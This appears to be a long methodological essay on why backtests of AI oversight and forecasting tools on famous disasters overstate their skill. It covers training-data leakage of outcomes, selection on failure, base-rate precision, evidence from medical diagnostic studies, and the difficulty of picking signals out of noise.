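Faint recall of the outcome helps a tool even more when the test has a pass mark. If a tool must give an attack at least a 20 per cent chance to pass, an honest forecast of 10 per cent fails. A faint memory that the attack happened need only raise that forecast by 10 percentage points, a ninth of the way to 100 per cent, for the tool to pass.

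Leakage therefore matters most when an outcome surprised people and many of them wrote about it afterwards, as with *Challenger*, 9/11, Dieselgate and most other disasters that people use to promote oversight tools. A software project that quietly ran over budget in 2018 would cause far less leakage.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Llama whether share prices had risen or fallen on particular dates. They included "unknown" as a third option and added up the probabilities Llama gave to the two definite answers. For the companies and days in their news sample, the yearly average of this sum peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic dominated the news. Separate questions about company investment produced much lower peaks in 2020 and in 2008, the year of the financial crisis.

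Zhang and Stadie tested their formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same body of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but stated the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's. They also varied the number of documents for each question from 0 to 64.

A single document that revealed the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The score did not improve on questions without such documents. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the clean copy had done best and 0.128 on the fifth where it had done worst.

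The formula had predicted an even larger benefit for the hardest questions, but on those, recall closed only about 16 per cent of the distance to the truth, compared with about half on easier questions. Very surprising outcomes therefore seem to be harder for a model to use. Heavy coverage may make up for this, since people have written far more than sixty-four documents about 9/11.

A model can also recall the wrong outcome. In Fezzi's study, 30 per cent of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped had in fact finished, and for DeepSeek's model the figure was 53 per cent. An oversight tool that made this error would raise false alarms, so leakage would make it look worse. Such errors are less likely with a famous disaster, because almost every account agrees on how it ended.

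### Two ways to measure leakage

An evaluator cannot detect leakage from scores alone. Zhang and Stadie propose two other points of reference: the training cutoff date and a second model that has not seen the outcomes.

A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually for events after its training cutoff, but its memory of outcomes has to stop at the cutoff. If the average error jumps upwards there, the size of the jump estimates how much leakage was reducing the error just before it. Li and colleagues found jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025. Each model got worse at its own cutoff, which is hard to explain by a change in the questions. However, they averaged their scores over three-month periods, so it is difficult to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep slope.

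In the experiment with planted leaks, the copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, and the clean copy showed one of 0.012. The method found the leak in the right place but overstated its benefit, which averaged only 0.024 on the affected questions. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy that read them also learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse.

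The other method compares the tool's model with a clean control, a model whose training data end before any of the test questions were settled. Suppose the tool scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.22 on questions from after it, which is 0.10 worse. The control scores 0.20 and 0.23 on the same two groups, which is 0.03 worse without any leakage. The extra 0.07 is the estimated leakage, so the tool's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.07, or 0.19.

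The control can be less accurate than the tool, but without leakage, the performance of both must change by the same amount over time. A weak model may be too poor at forecasting to benefit from fresh knowledge, in which case the method counts the tool's gain from that knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control for one model, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar profile, they found no significant leakage in the same model.

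After the comparison with GPT-5, none of the five leading models showed significant leakage, although the uncorrected scores had looked suspicious. A separate test found no significant jumps at the cutoffs of four models. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff compared with real-time forecasts from older models in the same family. But the comparisons with GPT-5 could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, and they would have missed leakage that was equally strong before and after the date tested.

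Neither method transfers easily to a famous failure. A jump at the cutoff measures leakage about events from the last few months of the training data, which people had little time to write about. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and every current model's training data contain decades of writing about it. Finding no jump at a cutoff in 2026 would provide almost no evidence about how well the model has memorized the events of 1986.

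A clean control for an old case would be a model whose training data ends before the disaster. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, built something close to this for recent years by training twelve models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The 2019 version could read the Manda Bay files without having seen any news of the attack. But it is very small by current standards, with only 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even the 2024 version scored 23.7 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Models this weak could hardly stand in for a tool meant to analyse intelligence reports.

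For disasters before the web, it is hard to imagine training even a small control model that doesn't know the outcome. Merchant and Levy (2025) point out in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that modern models need trillions of words or word fragments of text, much of it collected only recently. There may not be enough older text to train a capable model that knows nothing of events after 1985.

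### How finance researchers detect and subtract recalled outcomes

Researchers in finance call this problem look-ahead bias. They have studied it intensively because a trading strategy that seems profitable only because of leakage will lose money when someone uses it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the extra return from language models disappeared after researchers corrected for this bias and for testing only on companies that survived.

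Gao and colleagues use their date-only question to detect the bias. They had Llama judge whether each of 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. When the model showed no sign of recalling the next day's outcome, a judgement one step better, such as good instead of neutral, predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher. When it showed complete certainty about the outcome, the difference was 0.30 points. The link between recall and accuracy disappeared for headlines from 2024, after the model's training cutoff.

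The headlines still predicted returns in 2024, so the model had some real skill. The test shows whether recall is helping the forecasts, but not how much to subtract from the score. The effect also varies by task. A typical increase in recall (one standard deviation) strengthened the headline forecasts by about 32 per cent, but forecasts of company investment by only 12 per cent.

Yan and colleagues could measure the difference more directly because they had clean versions of the same model, each trained only up to a given year. They ran a similar test on 61,290 headlines. When each headline was judged by the version trained only up to the year before, a typical change in the model's judgement predicted a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 version judged every headline, the figure was 0.330, so most of the apparent skill was genuine. But the part of the 2024 version's judgement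 that differed from the clean version's also predicted returns, by 0.264 points for a typical difference, which is what leakage would produce.

Recalled outcomes can also serve as a benchmark. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from the returns a model remembers, to control for leaked information in the model's forecasts. An evaluator of oversight tools could similarly ask the model for a verdict on a past project, given only the project's name and date. If adding the full file did not improve the verdict, the test would have measured memory.

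Some researchers try to remove the influence of what the model has memorized as it writes. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) run the model twice in parallel, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out whatever it has memorized about the company and date. Their method, FinCAD, subtracts the second run's score for each possible next word from the first's. It subtracts more when the model is unusually confident about a particular date, because that confidence suggests it has memorized an outcome and not just the company's reputation.

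For the model with the largest correction, simulated returns from 2010 to 2020 fell by 67.1 per cent on average. The method also made old results a slightly better guide to new ones, raising the correlation between eleven models' rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. But the main tests covered only small models and five of the largest American companies, and the researchers note that models recall famous shares well but do little better than chance on obscure ones.

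Merchant and Levy use two small helper models, one trained on material to forget and the other on material to keep. The difference between their predictions steers a large model away from the unwanted knowledge. In their experiments, this clearly reduced recall of company mergers that Google's Gemma model had memorised, with almost no loss on a general test. But the method is sensitive to layout. If a helper predicts a company's stock symbol where the large model is about to write its name, the correction can become noise.

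The Manda Bay attack would be harder to remove from a model's knowledge than a merger or a price movement. An evaluator would have to remove the attack, the inquiries, the later changes in base security, and anything else that hints at them, while keeping everything an analyst knew in December 2019. Both subtraction methods also need the model's raw scores for each possible next word, so they don't work on a commercial tool that returns only finished text.

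Asking for the outcome directly is much easier. Before the test, the evaluator could ask the tool, with no files attached, whether anyone attacked a US base in Kenya on 5 January 2020. A confident "yes" should rule the case out. An answer of "unknown" is weaker evidence that the tool doesn't know the outcome than it seems, because a memory too faint to produce the answer could still raise a forecast from 10 to 20 per cent.

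## Choosing cases because they ended in failure

Even if neither the model nor the graders had ever heard of Manda Bay, *Challenger* or Dieselgate, a perfect score would be poor evidence that anyone should use the tool. Every case in the test ended in failure, so the tool had no opportunity to raise a false alarm.

Statisticians call it selection on the outcome when a researcher chooses cases by the result that the tool is supposed to predict. Researchers can use a set of failures to measure the tool's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate, however many failures the set contains. A program that predicted failure for every project would score 100 per cent on such a set.

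Developers could easily build a milder version of that program by accident. If they try several sets of instructions on a dozen disasters and keep the set that catches the most, they will tend to end up with a tool that warns too readily, because their test doesn't penalise needless warnings.

### Ten disasters among 10,000 projects

False alarms matter so much because disasters are rare. Consider an agency that runs 10,000 projects, of which 10 end in disaster. A tool catches 9 of the 10, a hit rate of 90 per cent. The value of its warnings depends mostly on how it treats the other 9,990 projects:

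| False-alarm rate | Disasters caught | Sound projects flagged | Precision | Score on a test made only of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | about 100 | about 8% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 10 | about 47% | 90% |

If one person needs two weeks to review a flagged project, the tool with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate creates about 40 years of work for the agency, and the tool with a 1 per cent rate creates about 4. A manager who saw only the results on past disasters could not tell the two tools apart.

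A tool with low precision can still be useful. At a precision of 8 per cent, an agency has to review about 12 flagged projects to find one that is in danger. It might accept that if a disaster would kill people and each review takes an afternoon. But the agency has to know the precision before it can decide.

In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

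precision = *h*·*b* / (*h*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

Testing a tool on failures provides only *h*. Adding projects that ended well provides *f*, but the evaluator still needs *b* from another source. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they recruit ill and healthy people separately. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that they are sampling from a population of unknown size, so they cannot calculate the probability that a person with a positive result is ill.

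An evaluator who ignores this can greatly overstate a tool's precision. Suppose the evaluator takes the tool that has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and tests it on the 10 disasters and 10 sound projects. It will give about 9 correct warnings and 1 false one, so its precision will appear to be 90 per cent. In the agency, more than 99 per cent of the same tool's warnings would be wrong.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low also takes far more cases than most demonstrations include. A tool with a true rate of 1 per cent has an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of raising no alarms on 20 sound projects, so a clean record on 20 projects is weak evidence of a lower rate. That chance falls to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for ruling something out, only at about 300 projects. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 sound projects without an alarm to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about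 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. These numbers assume that the cases are unrelated, so 300 projects from one office, with the same managers and forms, would be weaker evidence.

A handful of disasters is too few even to estimate the hit rate precisely. A tool that catches only 55 per cent of failures has a 5 per cent chance of catching five out of five, so a perfect record on five disasters barely rules out a tool that misses almost half. Primer's account of Manda Bay and the Dieselgate case study each used a single disaster.

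### Why famous failures are easier than most

An evaluator could still estimate the hit rate from a larger set of failures if they resembled those the tool would have to detect in practice, but famous failures usually don't. People remember a disaster partly because it makes a good story, with a simple cause and someone who tried to stop it. An official inquiry then collects and organizes the evidence.

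All of these features appear in the cases that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses to argue that AI companies may be drifting towards failure. The cases are *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The paper describes them as among the most thoroughly investigated organisational failures of the past half-century. In all three, it reports, people inside the organisation raised concerns through the proper channels, and others overruled them.

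In a teleconference the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued to NASA against launching. They feared that the rubber O-ring seals in the boosters could fail in the freezing temperatures forecast. A tool that reads a record of that call doesn't have to discover the danger, because the engineers already described it. Many failed projects leave no such record, because nobody noticed the problem or nobody wrote it down.

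The depth of an investigation also affects which causes it finds. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* compares the causes of accidents with the causes of failures in engineering projects. Many causes were about equally common in both, but some appeared more often in accidents, probably because accident investigations are generally more thorough. Inadequate procedures, for example, appeared far more often in accidents than in project failures. Part of that difference may be real, since an airline must have written procedures for flying its aircraft and a development project may not need them.

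After Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed, federal investigators examined the emergency procedures closely enough to criticise them for not telling pilots which actions to avoid. A cancelled software project rarely gets that kind of attention. A tool that looks for bad procedures would find them described in the crash report but might find nothing in the software project's sparse records, even if the project's procedures were just as bad.

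Suppose a tool catches 90 per cent of famous failures but only 40 per cent of ordinary ones. In the agency with 10,000 projects, the 10 failures will probably be ordinary, so the tool will catch 4. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, its precision will be about 4 per cent, half the 8 per cent calculated from its catch rate on famous failures.

Famous failures could also be harder to predict than others, since some became famous because they surprised people. But an event can surprise the public without surprising everyone involved. The *Challenger* disaster shocked the people who watched the launch, even though engineers at Thiokol had spent the previous evening warning about it. The effect therefore has to be measured for a given set of cases, as medical researchers have done for diagnostic tests.

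### What selection does to accuracy in medicine

A sound way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to give it to every patient who arrives with certain symptoms and find out later who had the disease. A cheaper way is the case-control design, in which researchers compare people they know to be ill with a separate group who are well. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this tends to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". The test then detects a larger share of the ill people than it would in a clinic, where some are only mildly ill, and raises fewer false alarms, because nobody in the healthy group has a condition that looks like the disease.

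Researchers often measure accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people who are ill divided by the odds among people who are not. For a test with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1 among the ill and 1 to 4 among the well, so the ratio is 16.

The same radiology article cites Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overstated performance about threefold. Tripling a ratio of 16 to 48 would make the test appear to have a hit rate of about 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 13 per cent, if both figures improved equally.

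Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect in 487 other studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy people gave odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary groups of patients. But only five studies used this design, and plausible values for that factor ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the true effect could be very large or absent. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Other case-control designs showed almost no inflation (a factor of 1.1).

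Rutjes and colleagues had firmer evidence about less extreme kinds of selection. Odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not take patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected their data retrospectively. Choosing *Challenger* and 9/11 is closer to choosing severe cases than to skipping a few patients, so the bias in evaluating oversight tools may be larger than these two factors.

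Rutjes and colleagues found the opposite effect in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test. These studies gave odds ratios only half as high as studies that selected patients by their symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors had already treated the obvious cases without the test and had never referred people who seemed well, which left the difficult cases in between. An oversight tool would often work in similar conditions, because organisations cancel many hopeless projects without any software and the tool would have to find the failing projects that had already passed ordinary review.

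Clinical prediction rules resemble oversight tools more closely than laboratory tests do, because they combine several facts about a patient into the probability of an outcome. In *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016) compared 287 studies of such rules. They counted a study as case-control if the researchers worked out the rule's prediction after the outcome was known, as happens in every retrospective case test. The case-control studies gave odds ratios 2.2 times as high as the rest, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.3.

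Small studies also inflated the results. When a study had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome, or fewer than 100 without it, the odds ratio was 1.9 times as high as in larger studies. No published demonstration on famous disasters includes close to 100 failures, and most include no successes.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. The biases it examined were generally stronger for sensitivity (the hit rate) than for the measure based on false alarms. This is a problem for tests on past disasters, which produce only a hit rate.

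The effect doesn't appear every time. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* combined nine studies, then removed the four that had recruited people with no suspected disease. The results barely changed. But with only five studies left, the plausible range for the hit rate ran from 59 to 92 per cent, so the analysis could have missed a substantial difference.

We can't assume that the factor of two or three from medicine applies to software that reads project files. But the medical studies show that selection can inflate accuracy even when researchers include healthy people for comparison. The accounts of Manda Bay, Iraq and Dieselgate included no equivalent comparison group.

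### Questions that people write after the event

Selection also affects the questions in forecasting tests. To get enough questions for a backtest, some researchers have a language model read old news articles and write questions that someone could have asked before the reported events. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the events in these questions tend to have happened too.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives odd examples from a question set by Dai and colleagues. One is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this in October, and anyone who did should have answered "almost certainly not". But a forecaster who knows the question comes from a news article should answer "yes".

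To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a weak language model from 2021, to answer questions without documents about the events. The news in question was too recent to be in the model's original training data. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always answering "yes" would be right half the time. DeBERTa was right on more than 80 per cent of the questions from Dai and colleagues. On four-option questions, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, its accuracy was up to 80 per cent.

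DeBERTa did much worse on questions from forecasting websites, scoring 55 per cent on Metaculus and 59 per cent on Manifold. The high scores therefore came mostly from the way the researchers had produced the questions. Paleka and colleagues reduced the problem by rebuilding the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, but DeBERTa still got 55 per cent right.

DeBERTa was trained on earlier questions from the same source, which taught it their style. A commercial oversight tool might not have this training, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts the tool to do well on a collection of disasters gives it much the same advantage.

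Dai and colleagues had tried to balance their set by adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues still judged over 90 per cent of the questions in the set too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit that this estimate is subjective. The method also misses questions that people would have asked. In 2024, for example, it would have been reasonable to ask about a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a model generating questions from the news will probably not produce that one.

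Even a question that someone asked in advance can give away its answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one set and at least 10 per cent in another.

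Tests of oversight tools are especially open to this problem because a failure often settles the outcome, while success can take decades to establish. If engineers finished a dam in 1990 and expected it to last 100 years, an evaluator in 2026 can know whether it will last that long only if it has already failed. A tool could deduce the failure from the fact that the answer is known, without reading anything about how the dam was built.

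Paleka and colleagues showed that such clues exist and that a weak model can use some of them, but they don't claim to have shown that any published forecaster did. An evaluator of oversight tools could run a similar check by giving a simple model only the titles and questions from the test. If the simple model can pick out the failures, a good score from the oversight tool proves very little.

### What inquiries into failures don't compare

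Most collections of failures begin with official inquiries, which have the same selection problem. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who studied intelligence failures, described it in *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), his review of the Chilcot Report, Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War. He observed that successes "appear self-validating" and seldom receive detailed scrutiny. The Chilcot Report repeatedly denied relying on hindsight, but the inquiry existed only because people already agreed that the war had been a failure.

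The inquiry found that intelligence agencies had been too certain, had not examined their assumptions and had overstated the reliability of their sources. Jervis argued that if Iraq had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed or cared about these faults. He thought Tony Blair's shortcuts around normal government procedure would also have looked like the usual way to handle a crisis.

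He complains that nobody makes the comparison that would show whether the faults predict failure. Suppose inquiries find overconfident analysts behind 9 out of 10 intelligence failures. If an equally close study of successes also found them in 9 out of 10 cases, overconfidence would be useless as a warning sign, but if it found them in only 2 out of 10, overconfidence would be a good one. An inquiry that studies only failures cannot show which is true, so a developer who builds a tool from its findings cannot know either.

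The Iraq case allows some comparison between mistaken and correct judgements. Jervis notes that the American and British agencies correctly judged that Saddam Hussein had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after his fall. An evaluator could give a tool the files on these two judgements as well as the files on the weapons. If the tool objected just as strongly to all three, its success on the weapons would be little evidence that it can tell bad judgements from good ones.

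People also seem to learn more when they study successes alongside failures. In a field experiment by Ellis (2005), soldiers who reviewed both their failures and their successes after each day of navigation exercises improved significantly more than those who reviewed only their failures. At the start, soldiers in both groups understood what had gone wrong in more detail than what had gone right. The experiment doesn't show that an AI tool would benefit in the same way, but it suggests that successes contain useful information that people tend to neglect.

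### What a failure case can show

Failure cases are still valuable for explaining how organisations go wrong. Barkett and colleagues use three disasters to illustrate the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to treat the breach as normal. Before *Challenger*, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings. Each safe flight seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

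A single well-documented case can show that this sequence is possible and what it looks like to the people involved, which could help a developer decide what a tool should look for. Barkett and colleagues note, however, that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

The paper doesn't always keep within this limit. Its abstract says that institutions building AI are predisposed to drift towards failure, and one of its four mechanisms is pressure to meet schedules and beat competitors. Many organisations that never have a disaster work under the same pressure. A tool that treated it as a warning sign would flag all three historical cases, but also a great many sound companies. The paper later acknowledges that the evidence from AI companies, such as resignations by safety researchers and changes to safety policies, also fits organisations that are learning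 and adapting.

The earlier shuttle flights show why it takes many cases to tell true warnings from false ones. A tool that warned about O-ring erosion would have warned about several flights that landed safely. A simple count would record those warnings as false alarms, although the danger was real. If the tool gave each flight a 5 per cent chance of disaster, neither one safe landing nor one explosion could show whether that estimate was right. An evaluator could check over several hundred flights whether about 5 per cent had failed.

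Famous failures are also useful for rejecting bad tools. Similarly, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues say in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that medical experts advise against case-control designs for a test's main evaluation but accept them for its first. They had to use the design to study hearing tests for children starting school, because so few of the children had hearing loss. An agency with 10 disasters in 10,000 projects has the same reason to start with its failures.

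At this stage, an evaluator learns much more from a miss than from a catch. Suppose a good tool would catch 95 per cent of famous disasters, while a poor one would still catch 80 per cent because the evidence is clear and the model may remember the outcome. An evaluator tries a tool on one disaster, thinking it equally likely to be good or poor. If the tool catches the disaster, the chance that it is good rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. If it misses, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A developer can therefore use a dozen famous disasters to discard weak tools before paying for a test that includes hundreds of successful projects.

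## Finding the warning among everything else known at the time

A test with hundreds of successful projects can still be too easy if each file holds only the documents that turned out to matter. Even within a failing project, people have to pick out the true warning from reports that are irrelevant, mistaken or deliberately false. Primer's account of Manda Bay is based on three reports, but Townsend recalled that warnings of attacks came in every day.

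### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The best-known study of this problem is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. She wanted to explain why American commanders had so many warnings but were still unprepared for Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. She drew on 39 volumes of congressional hearings, according to History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002). She called the information that pointed to what Japan actually did "signals", and the flood of reports that pointed to other outcomes "noise".

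Some of the signals were very good. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, repeatedly warned Washington that Japan seemed headed for war. In a video for the Hoover Institution, the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart says Grew even speculated once about an attack on Pearl Harbor.

Much of the noise was plausible too. Several warnings to commanders in the Pacific mentioned a Japanese move north into Soviet territory. Others named the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, but never Siberia or Panama. A tool that ranked these targets by number of warnings would have put the Panama Canal first.

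Zegart adds that there had been several false alarms about Pearl Harbor itself. False alarms dull people's attention, and this is partly sensible. An officer who has seen nine reports of an imminent attack come to nothing has good reason to doubt the tenth, even when it is true. A tool given only the tenth report has no record of the earlier false alarms, so it will look more alert than the officer was.

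Even the last-minute signals were ambiguous. Wohlstetter found plenty of support for "all the wrong interpretations" of them, which looked wrong only after the attack. Some of the best evidence was missing from the files. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models an analyst's decision to issue a warning, concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information. Software that scores documents one at a time would miss this evidence because the silence left no messages to score.

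Zegart also blames the lack of any organisation that could bring the reports together. If she is right, software that combined them might have helped in 1941, though it would also have combined the reports about Panama.

### What an inquiry leaves out

An inquiry starts from the disaster and works backwards. Investigators look for the documents that bear on what happened, and they have little reason to reprint the ones about Panama. This is a sensible way to explain a failure, but it removes most of the difficulty people faced at the time. An evaluator who copies every document from the report still has only what the investigators selected.

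The May 2002 controversy over 9/11 shows how clear a case can look after this sorting. History News Network describes it as centred on two documents from the previous summer: an FBI memo about Arab pilots taking flight training in the United States, and a CIA briefing that warned of a possible hijacking by Osama bin Laden. Read together, they seem to describe a single plot, so a tool given only these two documents has little left to find.

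An inquiry report rearranges events. Investigators can put a July 2001 memo next to an August briefing because they know the two belong together. Anyone who read the memo at the time had to decide whether to keep it in mind while other reports arrived for weeks.

### Seven years of diplomatic cables

Putting the noise back is difficult because few archives preserve it. One that preserves a good deal of it is the collection of declassified cables between the US State Department and its embassies. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) used these cables to test what the political scientist James Wirtz has called the First Law of Intelligence Failure, which holds that the warning signs are always there beforehand.

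Researchers studied two events of 1979 that are widely considered intelligence failures, the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. For each country, they collected cables from 1973 until the event. After they removed duplicates and unreadable messages, about 14,200 cables remained for Afghanistan and 31,300 for Iran. They used the years from 1973 to the mid-1970s as the comparison because no crisis came then, so analysts who raised no alarm had been right.

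A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, known as an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then looked for two kinds of warning:

- **A signal in the noise** was a cable unlike the others of its time. The software divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods, grouped similar ones and marked those that fitted no group. Kern and colleagues ran this with nine combinations of settings and kept a cable only if at least three of them marked it.
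- **A connection between dots** was a sudden change in the reporting as a whole. For each 30-day period, the software calculated the average position of the cables and how widely they were spread, then looked for abrupt shifts in either one.

Unusual cables appeared throughout the seven years and were slightly more common in the first half. Some from the last years look like warnings now, such as a 1978 report that the revolutionary leader Ruhollah Khomeini was acquiring arms from Libya. But others from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest in Iran that led to nothing at the time. Several unusual cables from Kabul in 1974 and 1975 reported instability under the Afghan president and growing Soviet influence over his army. Many of those from just before the invasion were optimistic about Soviet restraint, so they would have misled an analyst who trusted them.

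Abrupt shifts in the cables became more frequent as both crises approached, which gives some support to the idea that there were warning signs to find. In the Afghan cables, one shift appeared around the end of 1976 and another about a year later, with more towards 1979. In the Iranian cables, the software found between four and eight, depending on the settings, and noticeable ones began in late 1977. But the shifts were no larger than earlier fluctuations, so analysts would have had trouble telling them apart.

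Kern and colleagues are cautious about these results. They ran no statistical tests, because nobody can say exactly when success ended and failure began. The cables were only one of the sources that intelligence analysts used, and archivists had already removed routine messages such as those about visas. The software measures how unusual a text is, not how important, and one of its strongest outliers concerned the trade in dried apricots. A more capable tool could easily filter out cables like that one, but identifying which student protests mattered would still be necessary.

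The researchers also describe the proportion of unusual cables in two ways, as roughly constant over time and as lower before the failures. Either way, a tool that flagged every unusual cable would have flagged at least as large a share of cables in the quiet years as in the dangerous ones. A retrospective case test that used only the cables from 1978 and 1979 would not have shown this.

### Separation and threshold

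We can use signal-detection theory to calculate how much the noise matters. Suppose a tool gives every incoming report a danger score. In the simplest version, the scores of harmless reports form a bell curve, and the scores of true warnings form an equally wide curve with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d prime").

The threshold is the score above which the tool sends an alert. Lowering it catches more true warnings but also lets through more harmless reports. Kern and colleagues describe the same dilemma for human analysts, who either miss relevant information or are overwhelmed by irrelevant data. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other, but a larger *d*′ makes it possible to reduce both.

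For a chosen hit rate, the share of harmless reports that trigger an alert is

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*d*′ − *z*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average, and *z* depends on the hit rate. For a hit rate of 90 per cent, *z* is 1.28. If *d*′ is 3, the threshold must be 3 − 1.28, or 1.72, standard deviations above the average harmless report, and about 4 per cent of harmless reports score above it. If *d*′ falls to 2, the threshold drops to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate rises to 24 per cent.

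Suppose an office receives 500 harmless reports a week along with one true warning, and its staff have time to look into about 20 alerts:

| Separation (*d*′) | False-alarm rate at a 90% hit rate | Harmless reports flagged each week | Hit rate if staff can handle only 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | about 21 | 89% |
| 2 | 24% | about 118 | 60% |
| 1 | 61% | about 305 | 23% |

If the separation is 3, the staff can keep up with the alerts and catch nearly nine warnings in ten. If it is 2, they must either look into about six times as many alerts or miss two warnings in five.

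Even when the separation stays the same, the true warning is harder to pick out among more rival reports. With a *d*′ of 2, it gets the highest score 66 per cent of the time among 10 harmless reports, but only 17 per cent of the time among 500. An evaluator who tests the tool on an eleven-document file from an inquiry would therefore see it rank the right document first in about two cases out of three, while in the office the same tool would do so about one week in six.

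The investigators' file probably also makes the warning stand out more, because investigators leave out the reports that most resemble it but point to a different threat. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, a report about the Panama Canal could have looked just as alarming as one about Hawaii.

### Software that reads everything

One could reply that noise was a problem for tired people with too much to read, and that AI doesn't get tired. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this case well. It argues that analysts have access to more information than ever but lack the capacity to process, verify and combine it. Language models can now do much of that work.

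Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will end surprise attacks. But in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he accepts that it has perfect recall, summarises very well and assesses a situation almost instantly. Those abilities would deal with one real cause of failure, which is important reports going unread.

However, reading all 500 reports doesn't by itself increase *d*′, because the tool still has to distinguish the warning from reports that resemble it. Researchers have tested language models on a simple version of this task by adding distracting material to questions with known answers.

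*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared models on eleven sets of tasks, with and without distractions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractions, 70.8 with an unrelated document added, and 48.0 with added text that another model had written to look relevant without helping. On a set of questions that required several facts from different passages, its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4, but on competition mathematics it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. An oversight tool's work looks much more like answering those questions than solving competition mathematics.

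Giving the models tools such as a search function improved their scores on clean tasks. On tasks with distractions, models with tools did worse than the same models without them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

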